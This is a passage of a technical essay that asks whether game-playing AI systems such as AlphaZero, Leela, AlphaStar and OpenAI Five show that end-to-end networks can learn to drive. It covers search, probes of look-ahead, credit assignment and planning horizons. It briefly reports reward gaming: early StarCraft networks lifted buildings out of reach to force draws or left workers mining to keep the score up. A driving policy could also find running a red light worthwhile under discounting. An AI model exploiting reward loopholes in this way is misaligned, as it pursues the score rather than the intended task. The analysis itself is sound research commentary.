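Two problems weaken the result as evidence. The program's rating against other programs was only 2,299, perhaps because programs exploit occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people do. It also sometimes failed to make progress in winning positions, because several moves all looked certain to win and it had no memory of the plan it had been following. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99%.

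A smaller network trained only to imitate Stockfish's best move solved 65.7% of the puzzles. A network of the same size trained to rate every legal move solved 83.3%, and most of the advantage came from having about 30 times as many training examples. Like a list of best moves, a recording of a human driver shows what the driver did but not how much worse the alternatives would have been.

The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a scale that isn't comparable with the table above. However, deeper search doesn't always make up for poor judgement. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through. After examining 11 billion positions,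 Stockfish still evaluated its position as almost certainly winning, but the game ended in a draw.

Tampuu and colleagues give a different reason to think that a network can drive without search. They call driving a "behavior reflex task", because people often remember little of a route they have just driven, and argue that such tasks should be easier for end-to-end networks. This is reasonable, but it is in tension with their claim that driving resembles the games in long-term planning. If driving is mostly reflex, success at Go is little evidence about it, and Atari is the better comparison. The Go programs are relevant if driving does need planning, but they needed search.

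### Look-ahead inside the networks

Researchers have since looked inside game-playing networks to find out whether they plan in the looser sense, mainly using two methods. A probe is a small separate program trained to read a particular piece of information, such as the move after next, from the numbers inside the network. If it succeeds, the information is there, although the network may not use it. An intervention changes some of those numbers while the network is running. If the output changes in the expected way, the network uses them.

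In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to Leela's policy network with search switched off. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for a future move in the numbers for the square where it would land. They chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't, to leave out positions where simple rules of thumb are enough. In each puzzle they looked at the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

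In the main intervention, the researchers changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network on the changed board. They then copied the network's internal numbers for one square into a run on the original board. Copying the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Copying other squares had a much smaller effect, except for the square that differed between the boards and the square where the first move would land. The network therefore depends on information about a move it hasn't yet made. In a second intervention, the researchers set to zero one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information flows from one square to another. They chose the weight that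 carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this alone had an effect as large as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%.

The probe predicted the player's next move correctly in 92% of the puzzles. On a copy of the network with random weights it was correct in 15%, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned.

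Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces in the same network of moves further ahead, up to the seventh from the current position, counting both players' moves, though the signal is faint at that distance. In 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the later moves of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one continuation. Cruz could not settle whether this is true planning or elaborate pattern matching. Jenner and colleagues note that they chose complicated positions and that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do.

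Even when the look-ahead works, the network doesn't always act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have played after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working normally. The last layers had shifted the choice towards safe, quiet moves, which are usually sensible, but the correct move in these puzzles was usually a sacrifice. When they adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

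Ordinary search also solves these puzzles if it has enough time. The network seems to fail because it learned habits that work in the positions common in training but mislead it in rare ones. Driving is also mostly ordinary situations, with a few that call for an unusual action, so a driving network could have the same fault. Good average results wouldn't reveal it, and even superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents that sought out such weaknesses.

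Leela's network learned from the output of a search, so its look-ahead might be a compressed copy of that search. The study by Bush and colleagues is valuable because their agent had no search at any stage. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player notices. This model-free agent learned by reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. Its network has a memory and does three rounds of calculation before each move.

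Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would push a box off it, if at all. Together, these predictions look like a route map for the rest of the puzzle. The agent extends its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaces any route that turns out to be blocked.

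To test whether the agent follows these maps, they built puzzles with a short and a long route to the goal, then altered the network's internal numbers so that the map showed the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% when they made random changes of similar size. The same method made the agent push a box along the long route in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. When they forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps, its maps became more accurate and it solved more puzzles, as one would expect if it uses the extra time to search.

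This is the strongest evidence that trial and error alone can produce planning without a built-in search, and it supports the 2020 argument more directly than AlphaGo does. But the environment is simple, with a grid of 64 squares where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and the agent receives an exact list of what is on each square. Bush and colleagues say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

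### What a car would need in order to search

Search is easy in Go and chess because both players see the whole board and the rules are short and exact. The program knows the starting position for its search and can work out exactly what position any sequence of moves leads to without playing them. The rules also determine when the game is over and who has won. Silver and colleagues list all three uses of the rules in AlphaZero's search, and the network does not have to learn any of them.

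A car would first have to estimate the present situation from its sensors, including anything behind a parked van. It would then need a model that predicts what happens after each possible action, and small errors in that model add up. If the model were right 99% of the time for each tenth of a second, it would get a whole three-second sequence right only about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). AlphaZero's search tolerates some errors in the network's value estimates because it averages over many positions, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Averaging doesn't help if the errors all go the same way, as when the model always underestimates how often cyclists swerve.

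Other road users are the hardest part of driving to predict. AlphaZero plans as if its opponent will choose moves the way it would. This is safe in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, because an opponent who plays worse only makes winning easier. In traffic it can be dangerous, because a car that plans as if other drivers will brake as promptly as it would may pull out in front of one who is looking at a phone.

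Driving also leaves little time for search. AlphaZero had a minute per move in its matches, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 800 metres in that time. With 800 simulations, AlphaZero needed only 40 milliseconds for a chess move, in which the car would travel about half a metre. But it ran on specialised hardware, and the rules of chess take almost no computation to apply.

MuZero removes one of these obstacles by learning its own model and searching with it. It learned that model from vast numbers of games, and a car would need a simulator to do the same. Another option is to search only during training, as with Leela's policy network. Engineers could use a slow search in a simulator to find good actions and train a fast network to reproduce them, so the car wouldn't have to search. The network would also learn any errors in the simulator's model of how people drive.

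## StarCraft II and Dota 2: long games with hidden information

Search is harder in StarCraft II and Dota 2 than in Go and chess because much of the map is hidden and the game keeps running while the player thinks. Players also have far more to decide, as this comparison shows.

| Game | Decisions per game | Choices at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 80 | about 35 |
| Go | about 150 | about 250 |
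| Dota 2 (one hero) | about 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| StarCraft II | thousands | about 10^26 |

The StarCraft figure is so large because a player can give an order to any subset of an army, while each Dota 2 player controls one hero. Of all the games in the 2020 argument, these two have the most in common with driving. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues name self-driving cars among the real-world problems that require quick decisions on incomplete information in their 2019 paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

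### The Atari method at StarCraft II

DeepMind first tried the methods that had worked on Atari. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to train three kinds of network, one adapted from the Atari design, to play *StarCraft II* against the easiest of the game's built-in rule-based players. Each network trained for 600 million steps, and none learned to win a single game.

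The behavior they learned instead depended on the reward. One set of networks received a reward only at the end of the game, based on whether they won or lost. The best of these learned to play for a draw with the Terrans, one of the game's three factions, who can lift their buildings off the ground. It moved the buildings out of the enemy's reach until the game ended at the 30-minute limit. Another set was rewarded with the game's running score, which rises as a player gathers resources. Most of these left their first workers mining and built nothing more, because taking workers off mining lowers the score in the short run.

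The same networks did about as well as a novice on small practice tasks, such as collecting minerals with two soldiers. The difficulty was therefore in the full game, where a player must decide early which buildings to put up and may not learn whether the choice was right until the armies meet.

### What AlphaStar receives and how it acts

AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented two years later, receives an overview map and a list of units instead of the screen image. The list gives properties such as type, position and health, and leaves out enemy units that no friendly unit can see. AlphaStar also has a simulated camera, and the list gives little more than type and position for enemy units outside the camera's view. Even so, the list includes facts that a human player must work out or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy.

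One part of the network compares the units on the list with one another, and another part, a memory, carries information from one step to the next. The memory matters because some information is hidden, so if a scout glimpses an enemy airfield in the fourth minute, the list may not include it in the sixth.

DQN has one output for each joystick action, which is impossible with 10^26 choices. AlphaStar breaks an action into parts and chooses them one after another: what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. Each choice depends on the ones before it, an arrangement known as an autoregressive policy. Suppose the network gives "attack" a probability of 0.4. Given an attack, it picks three particular tanks with probability 0.5, and given both, it picks a certain bridge as the target with probability 0.3. The probability of the whole action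 is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06

This greatly reduces the number of outputs. With 300 kinds of order, 1,000 possible groups of units and a target grid of 256 by 256 points, a single list of all combinations would have about 20 billion entries, while three separate lists would have fewer than 67,000 in total.

AlphaStar does not use search. The researchers describe it as model-free and say that this avoids the problems search has when its model of the game is imperfect.

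### How much the human games contributed

DeepMind first used imitation learning to train AlphaStar to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22% of the rankings, then refined it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players.

Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The researchers say they didn't start there because a program trained this way has trouble discovering new strategies. If a program that fights well with ground troops tries aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground troops. To find out that aircraft are good, it would have to stumble on a long and precise sequence of steps. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's own account of the project, says there is "almost no chance" of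 finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

DeepMind therefore kept using the human games throughout reinforcement learning. Training penalized AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-trained version. In some training games, AlphaStar also received a description of how one human player had opened, such as the first 20 buildings and units, and earned extra reward for following it. In the final tests it received no such description and could choose its own opening.

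Vinyals and colleagues added the uses one at a time to measure the effect of each. In the ratings below, a program that never acts scores 0.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in opponent, "very easy" | 418 |
| Built-in opponent, "elite" | 603 |
| Imitation learning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation-trained network | 1,020 |
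| The same, with the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the reward for following human openings as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was worse than the game's "very easy" opponent. When it started from human data, reinforcement learning added only 84 rating points. Most of the later gain came from keeping the program close to human play while it practised. At this scale, the trial and error that sufficed for Go and chess was far from sufficient for StarCraft II. These tests used one map, one match-up between factions and limited training, so they don't prove that learning the game from scratch is impossible.

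Because recordings of human driving are plentiful, AlphaStar's method of imitating people first and practising afterwards could carry over to cars more easily than AlphaZero's, which relied only on practice. But AlphaStar's success doesn't show that a network can master a long task by practice alone, which is the claim people usually take from the game results.

During training, the value function also received the opponent's hidden information, which raised the win rate from 22% to 82% in a test against fixed opponents. The policy never had that information, so the finished program played without it. A driving simulator could supply the same kind of information during training, such as what is behind a parked van.

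### The league

Simple self-play has a weakness in games like these because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that plays only its latest copy may learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, forgetting what it learned before each time. DeepMind therefore trained twelve programs, four for each faction and with different roles, in a league of opponents that grew to almost 900 frozen copies from different stages of training.

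- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play some games against themselves and most of the rest against earlier members of the league.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses. A strategy that beats the current main agent is useful even if any other opponent would crush it.
- League exploiters look for strategies that no member of the league can beat.

The exploiters regularly go back to the imitation-trained network and start again, so they keep coming up with new attacks.

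A main agent plays most often against the past opponents it beats least often, because it learns nothing from games against players it always beats. If it beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight in the selection is (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive constant. With p = 2, three opponents that it beats 100%, 90% and 50% of the time have weights of 0, 0.01 and 0.25, so it plays the third in about 96% of these games and never plays the first.

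The exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, on the same scale as the table above. Plain self-play reached 1,519, close to the 1,540 for the mixture of self-play and past opponents. But its lowest win rate against earlier versions of itself averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Ratings against a fixed set of opponents would hardly have shown this difference.

### AlphaStar's result

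In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar won all ten games against two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The conditions favored the program. It had no camera to move, so it could attend to the whole visible map at once. It also played only one faction on one map, and TLO was not playing his usual faction.

DeepMind worked with professional players to set fairer conditions for the version in the 2019 paper. AlphaStar had to move its camera to see details and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It also reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds, in addition to the time it chose to wait between observations. When the researchers doubled the limit on actions during training, the rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411. They suspect that the faster program focused on refining its control of individual units and learned fewer strategies.

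AlphaStar then played on the game's official online server under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which opponent was the program. Its final version won 61 of 90 games. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three factions, and ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

Roughly 180 people still ranked above AlphaStar, so it was not superhuman in the way AlphaZero was. MaNa, one of the two professionals it had beaten, said he could still spot weaknesses in its play. Tampuu and colleagues were therefore right to claim only grandmaster level for StarCraft.

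### OpenAI Five's network and training

OpenAI's Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, learned almost entirely without human games. Five copies of one network each control one hero. The game engine sends each copy about 16,000 numbers 7.5 times a second, including the position, health and movement speed of up to 189 units. When an enemy hero goes out of sight, the copies keep receiving its last known details and the time since it was last visible.

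The network has 159 million adjustable numbers, 84% of them in a memory called an LSTM (long short-term memory) with 4,096 units. At every step, the LSTM combines the new observation with what it has stored. Learned "gates" control how much of the old content to keep, how much of the new to add and how much to pass on. The network calculates both the next action and the value function from the contents of this memory.

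OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, whereas DQN learns the value of each action and takes the best one. PPO compares the reward that followed an action with the value function's prediction. If the prediction was 3 points and the hero went on to collect 5, the action did 2 points better than expected, and PPO makes it more likely in similar situations. An action that does worse than expected becomes less likely.

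One lucky game could raise an action's probability far too much, so PPO limits the change. OpenAI Five's limit was 20%. If an action had a probability of 0.10 when the hero took it, the training objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12. Raising the probability further requires new games.

OpenAI Five trained through self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents served the same purpose as AlphaStar's league, but OpenAI Five had no specialised exploiters.

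If the only reward had been for winning, it would have come once in 20,000 steps, so Berner and colleagues wrote a detailed list of smaller rewards using their knowledge of the game. A hero earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold and lost 1 point for dying. Destroying a barracks, one of the buildings in the enemy base, earned everyone on the team 6 points and winning earned 5, but every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, destroying a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³ = 1.3 points. Without this rule, training would have concentrated on the late game, when the heroes are powerful and rewards come quickly. The program also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that a hero gained nothing from situations that were equally good for both sides.

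The heroes had to learn teamwork as well. Training mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average, according to a setting called team spirit:

reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 1 point, its teammates earn nothing and τ is 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI started with a low τ, so that each hero got clear feedback on its own fighting, and later raised it to 1.

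In a small experiment, the researchers removed the hand-written rewards and rewarded only the final result. The program learned much more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a simple rule-based program of OpenAI's and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. The hand-written rewards therefore greatly reduced the practice needed, but the network could learn to play passably without them, which is better evidence for credit assignment over long games than the main result.

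### The match against the world champions

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. OpenAI kept training the same network, using eight times as much computation in total. By April 2019 the network had trained for ten months and, by OpenAI's estimate, had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2. During those months the game's publisher changed the rules several times, and OpenAI enlarged the network and added new inputs. The engineers developed a method they called surgery, which adds new connections to a trained network while hardly changing its play at first. They used it more than twenty times and never had to restart training.

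On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, in 38 and 21 minutes. A few days later it won 99.4% of its games against the public. OpenAI then trained a second network from scratch, using the final settings throughout. After two months the second network won more than 98% of its games against the first network.

OpenAI had expected to need hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a program sets goals and another carries them out, but found that ordinary methods worked with enough practice. This is the best support in either game for premise 2 of the 2020 argument, that long tasks are within reach. The program even played better when the researchers had it consider rewards further in the future. Berner and colleagues were more cautious than some of their readers about generalizing the result. They expect the method to solve any continuous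 game between two opposing teams that can be simulated in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Traffic is not a contest between two teams, and learning to defeat opponents does not teach a network to share a road with other drivers.

At the event where OG lost, OpenAI also let people play on the same team as the program's heroes. The heroes had trained only with copies of themselves, but they worked with human teammates without further training, which surprised their developers. This is limited evidence of cooperation, because a demonstration game in which everyone on a team wants the same result is an easy test of dealing with people.

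### What OpenAI Five left out

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. It and its opponents could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once. The researchers tried training with up to 25 heroes, but before the match the program had reached only about the level of the top 5% of players with the added heroes. A separate test suggested that the number of heroes wasn't a great obstacle, since early training with 80 was only about 20% slower than with 17. That test covered only the first stages of learning, so it doesn't show whether a full-game version would have reached the same level.

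Rules written by people also made some of the decisions during play:

- which items to buy, following a fixed list for each hero;
- which of a hero's abilities to improve, again in a fixed order;
- which items to carry ready for use and which to store;
- what to do with the courier, a unit that brings items from the shop.

During training the program varied the shopping lists at random, using statistics on what people usually buy, the only human data it used. Berner and colleagues believe the network would eventually have played better if it had made these decisions itself, but they saw no need to change them after the program had reached superhuman level.

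Before each match against people, the two teams took turns choosing heroes, and OpenAI Five did use search for this step. Its network could estimate the chance of winning from the first moments of a game, and OpenAI ran this estimate for all 4.9 million possible line-ups. At each turn, a separate program picked the hero with the best estimated chance of winning against the opponents' strongest replies.

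The researchers said they supplied lists of numbers instead of pixels because they wanted to study strategy and high-level decisions, not vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the project's cost many times over. Both are good reasons for a study of planning, but they mean that the experiment did not test learning all the way from images to actions, and that an experiment that did would cost far more. OpenAI Five received the exact position of each visible enemy, whereas a car must work out the positions of the objects around it from camera images, even in rain and at night.

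Game-playing programs still read the game's data instead of the screen when they can. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra completed the first area of the online game in 40 minutes without dying. The model used the data that the game server sends and never looked at the screen.

### Looking for plans in OpenAI Five's memory

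OpenAI Five doesn't search during play, so any planning must happen inside the network. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for planning in the LSTM. They trained probes to predict events, such as the hero's next attack on an enemy building, from its memory. Later researchers used similar probes on chess networks.

The training signal for a future event was 1 just before the event and was multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each step further back. An attack 60 seconds away, or 450 steps, gave a signal of about 0.61. An attack ten minutes away gave less than 0.01, which is practically the same as no attack.

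In the first game against OG, the predictions showed an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. When the team was about to destroy them, the predictions also showed an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which came 29 seconds later. In the second game, the predictions of an attack disappeared when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower. According to the abstract, subgoals can be predicted "minutes before they are executed", but the results support 30 to 90 seconds. Versions of the network with more training allowed earlier predictions.

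This is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiments provide. Bush and colleagues changed the plan inside their agent and its behaviour changed, while Raiman and colleagues only read OpenAI Five's memory. That memory certainly contains the heroes' positions, from which a good commentator can also predict an attack a minute ahead. The probes could even predict which buildings the enemy would destroy, which OpenAI Five doesn't plan. The results show that the memory contains useful information about the next minute or so, but not that OpenAI Five used a plan to choose its actions.

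The 30 to 90 seconds are also much longer than the stretches of play used to train the memory, which lasted only 16 steps, or about two seconds. Anything the network learned about longer periods had to come through the value function, one stretch at a time, just as the value of a broken brick spreads backwards in Breakout.

### The four systems compared

Vinyals and colleagues call AlphaStar an end-to-end approach, and in a loose sense both it and OpenAI Five are. Both acted without search in games that last thousands of steps, but they started from a list of objects that the game engine supplied. DQN learned from pixels, but in games that mostly need little planning. Premises 1 and 2 of the 2020 argument are therefore both true in some sense, but the strict version of premise 1 holds for different games from the ones that best support premise 2. A car that learned to drive end to end would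 have to learn from raw input and handle a long task at the same time.

| | DQN | AlphaZero | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Yes, screen pixels | The exact board, so there is nothing to perceive | No, a list of units and a map | No, about 16,000 values from the game engine |
| One learned mapping from input to action | Yes | No, the search picks the move | Yes, from the list onwards | For most actions, but not for purchases |
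| No search | Yes | No | Yes | Yes during play, but not when choosing heroes |
| No hand-written parts | Nearly: cropping, frame skipping and reward clipping | No, the search uses the rules of the game | Nearly: a limit on the rate of actions | No: purchases, ability choices, item storage and courier |
| Human data | None | None | 971,000 recorded games, used throughout training | Only statistics on which items people buy |

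## Planning horizon: how far ahead games and driving require a system to look

Premises 2 and 3 of the 2020 argument are that the games and driving both require long-term planning. Hu counted the number of actions, which is one of four quantities that researchers call a horizon. The four can differ enormously for a single task.

- Episode length in decisions is the number of choices between the start of a task and its end. It is about 80 in chess and 20,000 in Dota 2.
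- Episode length in time is how long the task lasts. A Dota 2 match takes about 45 minutes, while a professional game of Go can take many hours although it has only about 150 moves.
- The discount horizon is the span of time over which future reward still counts in training. Engineers choose it when they set the discount factor γ.
- The consequence delay is the time between an action and the effect that makes it good or bad. It belongs to the task and varies from one action to the next.

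Planning is hard when the consequence delay is long, and a large number of decisions doesn't make it long. A 45-minute commute at ten decisions a second involves 27,000 decisions, more than a Dota 2 match, but hardly anything a driver does in the third minute matters in the fortieth. Had OpenAI Five acted on every frame of the game instead of every fourth, it would have made 80,000 decisions per match, and the game would have required no more planning than before. (None of the four is the effective horizon of Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, which measures how far ahead one must look before acting greedily on the results of random play becomes optimal.)

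### From the discount factor to seconds

To turn γ into a span of time, suppose that an agent earns a reward of 1 at every decision, forever. Its discounted return is

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Everything after the first term equals γS, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). The endless future is therefore worth as much as 1/(1 − γ) decisions without discounting. If each decision takes T seconds, the discount horizon is

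H = T / (1 − γ)

OpenAI Five acted every 0.133 seconds. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.998, its horizon was 500 decisions, or 67 seconds. With γ = 0.9997, it was 3,333 decisions, or 7.4 minutes. A reward one horizon away still has 37% of its full weight, and one twice as far away still has 14%.

Some researchers report the half-life, the delay at which a reward counts half as much as it would now. Solving γⁿ = ½ gives a half-life of n = ln 2 / (−ln γ) decisions. For γ close to 1, this is about 0.69/(1 − γ), or roughly 69% of the discount horizon. OpenAI (2018) reported that in one Dota 2 training run it gradually raised γ from 0.998, a half-life of 46 seconds, to 0.9997, a half-life of about five minutes. The longest half-life was half a second in the paper that introduced PPO and 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, a 2017 descendant of DQN.

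The horizon in seconds depends on both the discount factor γ and the time per decision. At γ = 0.999, a program that acts every 0.1 seconds has a horizon of 100 seconds, and one that acts every 0.3 seconds has a horizon of 300 seconds.

### OpenAI Five with longer horizons

Berner and colleagues tested whether their program could make use of distant rewards. They took a skilled version trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ of about 0.9993) and continued training copies of it with different horizons, keeping one at 180 seconds as a baseline. They then measured how often each copy beat the starting version. Copies with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest horizon tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller as the horizon grew.

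The game's rewards help explain why a longer horizon might matter. A hero earned 5 points for winning and 0.006 for each unit of gold. At the start of a 20-minute match, a horizon of 180 seconds gives the win about 0.13% of its full weight, or 0.006 points, about the same as one unit of gold. With a horizon of 12 minutes, the win keeps 19% of its weight and is worth 0.94 points, or about 157 units of gold. The program with the shorter horizon played well only because OpenAI's smaller rewards, for gold, kills and buildings, encouraged play that led to winning.

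The experiment shows that training stayed stable at horizons of 6 to 12 minutes and that the program benefited from them, which many researchers in 2018 did not expect. Berner and colleagues conclude that their method can assign credit over those periods, but the experiment doesn't show that the program planned 12 minutes ahead. The discount horizon sets how much distant rewards can count, and Berner and colleagues call it a proxy for credit assignment. The program may have improved because the longer horizon better balanced gold now against a building two minutes later. Probes of its memory found information about the next 30 to 90 seconds, far less than 12 minutes.

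OpenAI also tested only an agent that was already skilled, because its researchers did not expect an agent training from scratch to plan over long periods. The test therefore does not show whether a beginner could learn with a 12-minute horizon. OpenAI raised γ gradually during training, which suggests that its engineers thought a short horizon was a better start. Superhuman play did not require the longest horizon. The second network, trained from scratch, had not yet reached the final horizon setting when it was beating the first in nearly every game.

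### Driving on the same scale

A lane change takes a few seconds. A driver who joins a motorway from a 250-metre slip road at 90 km/h has ten seconds to find a gap. Getting into the correct lane two kilometres before a motorway exit, at 120 km/h, means acting a minute ahead, which is about as far ahead as a driver has to look once the route is settled. Missing the exit may add ten minutes to the trip, but the driver learns of the mistake at the exit.

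Researchers mostly test driving programs over short periods. In nuPlan and Waymax, two closed-loop tests that start from recordings of real traffic, a scenario lasts 8 to 14 seconds and covers less than 100 metres. At ten decisions a second, that is 80 to 140 decisions, about as many as in a game of chess or Go, so the number of decisions is a poor measure of how far ahead a system must plan. Routes in the CARLA simulator are longer, at one to three kilometres and several minutes. An eight-second scenario can't penalise a decision whose bad effects appear in the ninth second, so a good score in nuPlan or Waymax is almost no evidence that a system can plan a minute ahead.

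Driving programs can still train with horizons as long as those in Dota 2. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GigaFlow, an Apple simulator in which up to 150 copies of one policy drive around the same town. The policy acts every 0.3 seconds and trains with γ = 0.999.

| System | γ | Time per decision | Discount horizon | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
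| Agent57 on Atari, longest setting | 0.9999 | 0.067 s | 11 min | 7.7 min |
| OpenAI Five, start of the 2018 run | 0.998 | 0.133 s | 67 s | 46 s |
| OpenAI Five, later in the same run | 0.9997 | 0.133 s | 7.4 min | 5.1 min |
| GigaFlow | 0.999 | 0.3 s | 5 min | 3.5 min |

GigaFlow's horizon is 300 seconds, longer than the 180 seconds of the Dota 2 agent in OpenAI's experiment. But it spans 1,000 decisions, compared with 3,333 for OpenAI Five at γ = 0.9997. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues arrived at GigaFlow's 0.3-second step, which is long for driving, through an automatic search over training settings. A longer step means fewer decisions between an action and its reward, which makes credit assignment easier.

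An episode in GigaFlow lasts at most 360 seconds, or 1,200 decisions. When time runs out, training adds the value function's estimate of the reward still to come, as if the drive went on. Sisask and colleagues do the same with episodes of only 20 to 40 seconds. The length of a training episode therefore doesn't indicate how far ahead the policy learns to consider rewards.

Even a horizon of five minutes distorts driving a little, because any discounting makes a reward worth less the longer a car waits for it. Suppose that a GigaFlow car stands at a red light just before its goal, that reaching the goal earns 1 point, and that this car's penalty for crossing the line on red is 0.1. (The simulator gives each car its own penalty, between 0 and 1, to produce cautious and reckless drivers.) Running the light earns 0.9 at once. After a ten-second wait, or 33 decisions, the goal is worth 0.999³³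 = 0.97, so the car does better to wait. After a one-minute wait, or 200 decisions, it is worth only 0.82, so the car does better to run the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at ten seconds in training for this reason. They report that the trained policy also waits at much longer red lights in the benchmarks, and attribute this to the policy reacting only to the present situation.

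### What a route planner takes over

In driving, the longest delays between a decision and its consequences come from the choice of route. A wrong turn in the first minute may delay arrival by ten minutes. But a driving program doesn't have to learn to choose routes by trial and error, because a navigation program can quickly find the shortest route on a map, and the policy only has to follow it.

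GigaFlow calculates the driving distances between all relevant places on the map before training begins. The policy receives points along the nearby lanes, 40 metres apart and up to 200 metres away, each with its distance to the next goal. At a junction, the points on the left-hand road might be 900 metres from the goal and those on the right-hand road 1,400. At 36 km/h the shorter route would take 90 seconds, but the policy can choose it just by comparing the two distances, which work like a precomputed value function.

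Intermediate goals, or waypoints, shorten the delay further. A GigaFlow car has up to three waypoints before its final goal, spaced 20 to 200 metres apart, or 2 to 20 seconds at 36 km/h. The first can be anywhere on the map. Sisask and colleagues give each car up to eight waypoints, on average five seconds apart at the speed limit, and a reward of 0.25 for reaching each. Their policy receives only the next two, which usually cover about ten seconds of driving.

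This leaves the policy with the problem of getting into the correct lane in time. Sisask and colleagues built 128 scenarios in which a car has to turn but starts in the wrong lane. Their Transformer policy turned from the wrong lane only once. Before right turns it changed lanes almost immediately in about 90% of cases, but before left turns it changed only one to three seconds ahead. That was early enough in the test, but on a busy road a driver who changes lanes that late depends on other drivers making room.

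A map also doesn't show a lorry that is blocking the street, so the policy has to handle such events itself. When researchers placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead of a GigaFlow car, the car chose another road. With a route planner, driving usually requires a program to look from a few seconds to about a minute ahead. That is close to the 30 to 90 seconds that researchers could read from OpenAI Five's memory, and much shorter than a Dota 2 match.

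### Is driving mostly reflex?

The reflex argument of Tampuu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They reason that because people drive when tired and remember little of the route, the task should be easy for a network too.

A driver's memory of a trip is evidence about attention, though, not about looking ahead. An experienced driver who lifts off the accelerator when brake lights come on three cars ahead is acting on a prediction, and will have forgotten it a minute later. Leela's chess network likewise picks a move in a single pass, yet its calculations contain information about later moves. The trips that people forget are also mostly familiar ones, where they already know the route and the right lanes. The same people may turn down the radio when looking for an address in a strange city. Tired drivers crash more often than rested ones, so the fact that they usually arrive shows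 only that most kilometres are easy.

GigaFlow provides better evidence for the reflex view. Its policy has no memory and does no search, and it picks each action from the current observation in one pass through a network with about 3 million parameters, a fiftieth the size of OpenAI Five's. So once a program knows where everything is, it can drive well in simulation by something like reflex. But GigaFlow's policy can decide this quickly because its training, which used a five-minute discount horizon, took later consequences into account.

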